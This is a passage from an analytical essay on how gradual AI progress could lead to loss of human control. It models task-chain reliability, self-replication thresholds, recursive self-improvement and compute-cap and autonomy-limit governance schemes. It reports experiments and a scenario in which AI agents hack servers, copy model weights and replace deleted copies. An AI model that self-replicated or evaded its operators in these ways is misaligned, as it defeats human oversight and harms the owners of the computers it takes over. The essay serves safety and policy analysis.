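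One reply is that even slow processes have thresholds. In what Barrett and colleagues call accumulative loss of control, threats and vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point. There may also be a last year in which reversing course is still practical, which would be a point of no return even if nobody noticed it at the time. But that year would depend on laws, markets and habits at least as much as on any AI system, so it would not correspond to a limit on a single system's autonomy or generality. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potential "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to identify when control is lost, especially in advance. Their review found that most scenarios describe bounded losses, but this is not evidence that gradual loss of control is unlikely, because they excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain.

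*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) criticizes the concept of AGI, and if the concept is as empty as the title implies, it cannot mark a limit. This is a fair objection to any law that simply banned "AGI", since two experts could disagree about whether the ban applied to a given model. Definitions that refer to "general-purpose" systems, as the International AI Safety Report's does, have a milder version of the same problem. Von Wendt's definition avoids it because it depends on whether people can still correct or stop the system. That is hard to test in practice, because the most direct way to find out whether an AI can defeat every attempt to stop it is to let it try.

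## How gradual progress could produce a sudden change

Smooth improvement in AI could lead to a sudden loss of control through three mechanisms that are simple enough to calculate: long tasks in which every step has to go right, AI systems that copy themselves, and AI systems that do AI research.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task. If failures are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a rise in p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the chance of success from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Someone who tested only the whole task would see an agent that almost always fails become one that usually succeeds, even though its performance on single steps had only gone from good to very good.

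| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | Practically 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 steps when p is 0.99, and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the agent can therefore finish tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

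Real agents can do better than p^n by noticing and repairing their mistakes, or by trying again. An agent with about a 0.5 per cent chance of completing a task has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Repeated attempts matter less if the first failure alerts a human operator who then stops the agent, so p^n may describe an escape from a closely watched computer better than it describes most office work.

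### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They inferred that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

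Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth curves when they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, though they accepted that some genuine jumps could exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size. If a benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a pass mark, the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single size.

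An exam that accepts only a perfectly correct long answer has a similar effect, because the model must get every token (a word or fragment of a word) right. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives a formula in which the negative logarithm of the chance of success is proportional to N × S^(−α), where N is the number of tokens, S is the model's size and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.5, making the model 100 times larger would divide the negative logarithm by ten, enough to raise the chance of success from 0.5 per cent to 59 per cent, even though the chance of getting each token right would rise gradually.

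Later experiments found jumps that scoring alone doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, measuring both their accuracy and the probability they assigned to the right answer. On every measure, performance started to improve only once a model's training loss, its average error at predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

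Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires, because training starts from random weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in this random start. On an addition task, the models fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models of 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. Larger models are more likely to acquire such an ability, so the average over many models can rise smoothly with size, while a company that trains one very large model will find that it either has the ability or lacks it.

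Both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right. Scoring explains many of the jumps, but some small models do change abruptly inside. It isn't clear how much of the second finding applies to the largest models, because nobody trains them ten times to compare the results. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. A jump that comes from scoring can matter as much as any other for the control boundary, because an attempt to escape from a company's computers is pass-or-fail by nature. Schaeffer and his co-authors' argument is still reassuring, since it implies that someone who measured the right underlying quantity could often have predicted the jump.

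### Copies that make copies

In the example of the hosting company, an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and replaced the copies that people deleted. Whether such an outbreak dies out depends on R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down.

If R is below 1, one copy leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself. That is 2 copies when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, so the average number of copies keeps growing until no vulnerable computers are left or people improve their defences.

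A small gain in skill can take R past 1. Suppose each copy attacks one computer a day and runs for 20 days on average. If 4.5 per cent of the attacks succeed, R is 0.9 and the outbreak ends after about ten copies. If 5.5 per cent succeed, R is 1.1. Defenders could then bring R back down to 0.88 by finding each copy after 16 days instead of 20.

An outbreak can still die out by chance when R is above 1, because the first few copies may all fail. Consider a case where R is 1.1 and the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent chance events. One copy's line dies out only if every successor's line does, so the probability q that it eventually dies out satisfies q = e^(1.1(q − 1)). This gives q ≈ 0.824, so the line survives with a probability of about 18 per cent. If ten copies get out separately, the probability that at least one line survives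 is 1 − 0.824^10, or about 86 per cent. If a single escaped copy's line dies out, that is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1, since more than four in five such lines would die out even at R = 1.1.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks some of the skills that determine R with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

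AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to do several of these things in sequence without anyone noticing. A sequence of four stages would succeed about 13 per cent of the time if each stage had a 60 per cent chance of success, and about 66 per cent of the time if each had a 90 per cent chance. AISI also treats failure on the tests as more informative than success. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or would try to without being told.

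In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence instead of its parts. They told agents to break into a web server, steal its login details and install a working language model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs. Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16 per cent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused.

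All the models broke into the server at high rates, but they differed much more in how often they completed the whole task. Air and colleagues divided each run into eight milestones. If the milestones had been equally hard, the rise in the completion rate from 16 to 81 per cent between two consecutive versions of Opus would correspond to a rise from about 80 to 97 per cent in the success rate on each milestone.

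The experiment was much easier than the real world. Each server had one simple vulnerability and no other defences, and the Claude and GPT models copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because they had no access to their own. The Qwen model copied its own weights in 19 per cent of runs against the first server, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent against a second and 6 per cent against a third. In a separate trial, a smaller Qwen model started in Canada and spread through servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

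These percentages are success rates per attempt, not values of R. At 6 per cent, R would reach 1 if a copy could make about 17 attempts against equally weak servers before anyone shut it down. We can't tell from Air and colleagues' success rates alone whether a copy on the open internet would get that many. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading on its own. But R works the same way whoever starts the outbreak, and a criminal who releases ten copies makes it much more likely that at least one line survives.

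### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. They start with a model of innovation from the economist Charles Jones:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

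A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Ȧ is how fast A increases, and L is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises.

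The return to research is r = λ/β. If research effort grows by 1 per cent a year, efficiency, A, can grow steadily by r per cent a year. When people do the research, faster growth requires hiring researchers faster. If AI does the research instead, and effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if r is greater than 1.

For example, suppose that β is 1 and efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows. If r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months. Some other limit would have to slow progress before then, because efficiency can't really double infinitely many times.

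Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so r is about 1, which is the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain. One study they cite estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training the largest models, while another estimates tenfold for the whole process. If effort triples each year, r would be about 0.8 using the first figure and 2.1 using the second.

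The simple condition, r > 1, also assumes that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with measurements where they can. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. When r is 1, progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

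The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was doubtful whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They judge that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, but they think the feedback is getting stronger.

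This conclusion depends heavily on r. The estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency would lower the required gain to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent that the survey implies. Other uncertainties could raise the required gain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r smaller unless efficiency also grew faster. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

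### Whether bottlenecks would stop the acceleration

The most common objection to runaway AI research is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait for experimental results. How much this would slow research depends on how well clever thinking can replace experiments. One study tried to measure this from past changes in the prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive.

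Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Past algorithmic progress has helped mostly at large scales, which is consistent with this. But developers may have found algorithms that work at large scales because they were building ever larger models, and they might find a different kind if they were limited to the chips they had.

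Acceleration could also end because AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. AI might therefore produce a burst of rapid progress that ends when the easy improvements run out.

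A burst of progress could still be enough to cross the control boundary. A bottleneck makes a system safe only if it stops progress before the system can evade its operators, and none of these arguments includes an estimate of where progress would stop. The METR note considers several possible limits, including data, compute and experiments, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

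*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a threshold that looks even more like the one for self-copying. In its model, small gains lead to larger ones in later generations of AI if χa/σ is above 1. Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

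Crossing this threshold might be hard to notice at first. In Burtsev's main scenario, gains take half a year to feed back into research. With that delay and the scenario's starting values for the speed and difficulty of research, a reproduction number of 1.1 would make the effect of an extra gain grow by only about 0.8 per cent a year. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so the 0.8 per cent is not a forecast. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because a company can speed up research by spending more while the feedback stays below the threshold.

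Companies can also cross the threshold together when none of them would cross it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published results, software and departing employees. Their combined number is 1.1. An inspector who examined either laboratory separately would conclude that its improvements were dying away.

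### Approaching a threshold from below

Chains get longer as R approaches 1, so their length can in principle give warning. If one release of an agent led to about 2 copies, and later releases led to 10 and then 100, an observer who knew the formula could tell that R had risen from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99. Nuclear reactor operators routinely reason this way.

In a reactor, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, and k is below 1, each neutron from a steady source leads to M = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all. The same formula applies to copies of an AI. Operators increase k by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. When k reaches 1, the reactor is critical, meaning the chain reaction sustains itself.

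M is awkward to watch because it rises towards infinity and no particular value marks the critical point. In a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, DOE (1993), operators instead plot 1/M, which falls to zero at that point. They usually don't know the strength of the neutron source, so they estimate 1/M by dividing their neutron detector's initial count rate by its current one. The first three columns below come from DOE's worked example. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest readings would reach zero.

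| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Neutron counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13 |

With the rods withdrawn to 6 inches, the count rate has not yet doubled, but the operator can already predict that the reactor will become critical at about 13 inches. The first prediction was dangerously high, and an operator who trusted it and withdrew the rods to 20 inches would have gone far past the critical point. The method is safe because the operator moves the rods a little at a time, checks the count and predicts again.

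It also relies on the operator knowing that withdrawing the rods raises k, and holding other conditions steady. AI developers have no single control like this. Training compute is one candidate, but new algorithms, data and tools also change what a model can do. AISI raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by giving it better instructions, tools and supporting software. For self-copying, R also depends on other people's defences, so it could rise even if every AI stayed the same.

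Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point above Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index. But a small gain on a general index can come with a large increase in a particular danger. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the result jumped from 16 to 81 per cent between one version and the next. A tester who had seen only the 6 and 16 per cent results would have had little reason to predict 81.

A reactor is also safe to measure close to the threshold, because at k = 0.99 the chain reaction can't sustain itself without the neutron source. But measuring the real R of an AI that could almost spread by itself would require releasing it, and at R = 0.99 each release would put an average of about 100 copies on other people's computers. Testers can use an isolated network instead, but then they learn R only for that network, with the weaknesses and defences they gave it.

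Long tasks are easier to measure safely because their steps can be tested separately. An agent with 90 per cent reliability per step would complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so a short test of the whole task would probably show nothing. Testing the steps would reveal the 10 per cent error rate, and the tester could work out how far it had to fall for the agent to complete the task reliably. This supports testing components, as AISI does. But the tester has to know what the steps are, and the experiments with random starts suggest that one model may lack an ability a step requires and the next may have it.

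Something like the reactor method might work best for AI research, because companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research without endangering anyone. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating the strength of the feedback, and predicting when it might cross 1, is arguably the most important measurement for this purpose. But they have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to better AI, and the companies hold much of the data they ask for. The measurements would also lag, since a gain may take months to show up in the next model, and by then the company may have changed several other things.

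Reactor operators can push the control rods back in if the critical point turns out to be closer than they thought, but a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

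## Schemes that forbid before danger is shown

A precautionary scheme limits some kinds of AI system until people have shown that they are safe. Inspectors therefore need something they can check before anyone knows how dangerous a system is. Two detailed schemes use compute. Aguirre would cap it worldwide and, below the cap, apply stricter rules to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap a thousand times lower. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already called for a worldwide limit.

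Other proposals restrict the kind of system people build. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) both argue for stopping short of full autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose AI that is intelligent but lacks agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Von Wendt argues for AI that is strong but narrow.

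| Proposal | Variable | Where the line is | What happens on each side | What would move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Compute, then the number of strong properties | 10^27 operations in total, or 10^20 per second in use | A ban above; below, duties that grow with the number of strong properties | International agreement: down if algorithms improve, up if developers can prove safety |
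| Scher and colleagues | Training compute | 10^24 operations, with monitoring from 10^22 | A ban above, inspection in the middle, freedom below | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much control people hand over | Writing and running code beyond set constraints | No development beyond it; semi-autonomous systems short of it | A change in the balance of risks and benefits |
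| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives | A system that develops its own, without responsible human oversight | No such systems; other autonomous AI may go ahead | Nothing; the ban has no time limit |
| Bengio and colleagues | Agency | Between predicting and pursuing goals | Predictors first; agents only with safeguards, if at all | A safe way to build agents |
| Von Wendt | Generality | Somewhere in a grey area | Strong narrow AI, but no general AI that people can't control | Knowing how to control general AI |

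### Caps on compute

Compute suits a ban because people can count it and the hardware is scarce. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips used for large training runs. Aguirre proposes building part of the enforcement into the chips. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor could check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

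Aguirre calls his plan "closing the gates." The cap of 10^27 operations was higher than any developer had reached when he published it in March 2025. It covers all the computation behind a system's output, including the preparation of its training data. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the small model's total includes the larger one's compute. Otherwise, a model could gain much of another's ability while appearing to have used little compute. The second cap limits how fast a system can compute, to roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at once.

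Systems below both caps fall into risk tiers. Most of the duties in these tiers involve a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Tier | Systems | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case |
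| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on that risk, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Ban | Ban |

A system has strong autonomy here if it can carry out complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if people could easily make it do so, whether or not it is permitted to. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks.

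Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he would change liability law first. Companies that build or run systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could show they were at fault. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They would limit training compute instead because that measure is available. Under their proposed agreement, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run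 on site and in writing. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, but could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that that many chips would need around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so an illegal run of 10^24 operations would take nearly two years.

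The ban starts slightly below the training compute of some leading models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is that researchers have been solving alignment problems for years.

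### Five familiar systems under two schemes

The two compute schemes treat the five systems from the first section differently. Aguirre names AlphaFold, self-driving cars and GPT-4 as examples in his definitions. The other placements come from applying the rules as written, with some guesswork because companies often keep their training compute secret. The last column shows what would happen if somebody wanted to retrain the system from scratch.

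| System | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | RT-1, for autonomy | Free |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | RT-1 for autonomy, or RT-2 if it drives as well as an expert | Depends on compute, but could get an exemption |
| AlphaFold | RT-1, for intelligence | Free or monitored |
| Chatbot without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | RT-1, for generality | Monitored or banned |
| Model with tools (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | RT-2, or RT-3 if it counts as an expert | Banned |

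The lawn mower, AlphaFold and the chatbot share a tier under Aguirre's scheme because each is strong in one property. A regulator would still have to treat them differently, which the phrase "risk and use" allows. Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, so the leading agents of late 2026 probably belong in at least RT-3.

Removing Claude's browser would not change where either scheme places it, because Scher and colleagues count only training compute and Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes what people could easily make a system do. Like von Wendt, both schemes therefore judge a model by what it could become once somebody connects it to tools.

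### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

The most serious objection to these caps is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Aguirre himself describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so models just under the cap become more capable every year.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited estimates ranging from 2.5 to 10. How long a cap would work depends heavily on which rate is right. Scher and colleagues' cap is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and each scheme starts monitoring at a hundredth of its own cap.

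| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |

At the fastest rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained right at the cap with a training run too small to require reporting. After three years, a model that once took 10^27 operations to train would take 10^24. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

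Both schemes allow the cap to be lowered as algorithms improve. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed, the cap would stay the same while the models it allowed became more capable, so either government could loosen the limit in practice by vetoing every reduction.

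Scher and colleagues would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. If the ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to 10 per cent, a 100-fold fall in the computing power needed for a given capability would take about 48 years instead of four. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But one successful secret project could undo years of restraint, since an algorithm is much easier to hide or copy than a building full of chips.

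A low cap may last longer than the table implies, because past improvements in algorithms have helped mostly at large scales. But a developer limited to 10^24 operations would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scales.

A training cap also misses improvements made after training, such as the better instructions and tools that AISI used to raise a model's hacking score. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, though Aguirre's cap on speed limits this somewhat. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because controls on the use of models would be more intrusive. One reason they give for acting early is that once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control its use.

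These weaknesses make compute a bad measure of danger, but a cap could still work with a large enough safety margin. Someone who thinks danger starts at a capability that now takes 10^27 operations has some reason to prefer a cap at 10^24. The disagreement is then over how quickly the margin shrinks and whether anyone would restore it in time.

### Harmless systems above the line

A large safety margin means banning systems that would have done little harm. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and none had escaped human control. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would have made it illegal to train any of these models. They accept that their plan gives up useful AI, but argue that setting the cap too high would do far more harm.

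They also provide for exemptions. The technical body could allow training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 operations. Suppose a company wants to train a model on the world's medical literature so that it can advise doctors. An inspector would have to decide whether the result would be a medical tool or a general model with extensive medical knowledge. Limiting compute was attractive because it avoided such judgements, but every exemption requires one. Companies could easily dispute these decisions because there is no agreed scale of generality.

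Aguirre's tiers have the same difficulty, because "strong" and "weak" are also matters of judgement. His strict liability helps by making the developer argue that its system is narrow or passive, instead of making a regulator prove that it isn't. This would burden small companies with harmless products, though Aguirre would exempt them from strict liability if they showed that they had stayed within a tenth of the compute caps.

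A line can also miss dangerous systems. Aguirre suggests that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses should go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Neither compute nor the number of strong properties would identify it, so this part of the scheme needs a list of dangerous subjects.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face describe five levels of agent, ranked by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's answer. At the second, the model chooses which of two paths the program takes. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

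Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people hand over control. At a middle level of autonomy, an inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool. If it also decides what to do next, one error can lead to others, and if nothing limits what it can do, the result may be unrelated to what the user wanted. An outsider who hijacks an agent could make it reveal private information, then use that information to find more victims. Some benefits also grow, since an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

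Their line is hard to apply. Their description of the top level covers any model that creates and runs new code, including an agent that writes a ten-line program to sort a spreadsheet on a sealed-off computer. But their definition of a fully autonomous agent would exclude this agent, because it requires that the code go "beyond predefined constraints". The definition seems better, because the seal protects people. But to apply it, an inspector has to know whether the seal would hold against this particular agent, which is the original question about the control boundary.

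Adewumi and colleagues instead draw the line at systems that develop their own objectives, the third level of their scale. At the first level a system achieves objectives people set, and at the second it adapts to changes around it. An agent that writes whatever code it likes to carry out an order would cross Mitchell and colleagues' line but not this one. An agent that chose its own objectives but could act only through three fixed tools would cross only Adewumi and colleagues' line. They also say that autonomous weapons at the second level are enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversees them, which suggests that oversight matters more to their case than who sets the objectives.

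They reject any time limit on the ban because some of their arguments don't depend on the current state of technology. This makes the ban stricter than either compute scheme, since it would apply even if researchers learned to build fully autonomous AI that was reliably safe. In that case, defenders would have to explain what the ban still protected people from.

### Intelligence without agency

Bengio and colleagues think most of the benefits of advanced AI come from understanding the world, while the worst risks come from acting in it. They propose a "Scientist AI" in which one part generates theories that could explain the data and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

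Suppose people in a town are falling ill. The system might give a 70 per cent probability to contaminated water and 30 per cent to spoiled food. If the chance of a new case tomorrow is 20 per cent under the first theory and 60 per cent under the second, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32 per cent. The system could also work out that testing the water would best distinguish the two theories, but people would decide whether to do the test.

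A predictor could still influence the world through its answers. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might discourage her supporters and so cause her to lose. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes one way the system could pursue a hidden goal, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do read it.

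They expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more compute, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more compute should bring it closer to that solution. Bengio and 15 co-authors developed the idea mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026). They argue that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also make coordinated deception harder. LawZero, a non-profit that works on the Scientist AI, presents this work as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

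*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on a web forum, argues that the plan would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the proposed method wouldn't produce the intended system. It also questions, on philosophical grounds, whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 mathematics partly answers the first objection because it addresses goals that might arise inside the predictor, but it can't show that engineers will be able to build a predictor that meets its assumptions.

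Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. That limit would have to account for how often agents act. If they took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, there would be about one harmful action a day on average.

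In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggested that non-agentic AI may be a path towards safe agents. His line would therefore move if predictors helped researchers learn how to build trustworthy agents.

### The pull from tools to agents

Even if a safe tool exists, its users may gain by turning it into an agent. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step of a 200-step task, the approvals take 100 minutes, which a company can save by dropping them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools commercially because they don't have to wait for people. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up, compute or try next learns more than one that only answers questions.

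Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A customer who wants a translation or a bridge design generally has little use for a system with broad goals of its own. Drexler thought even AI research could work this way, with some services proposing designs and others testing them.

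Companies now commonly deploy their strongest models as agents, which supports Gwern's view of the direction AI would take. But Drexler did not argue that AI would stay passive. An agent that fixes a software bug and then stops is close to one of his services, even if it works alone for hours. Demand for agents with broad, lasting goals, such as running a company, would be strong evidence against him.

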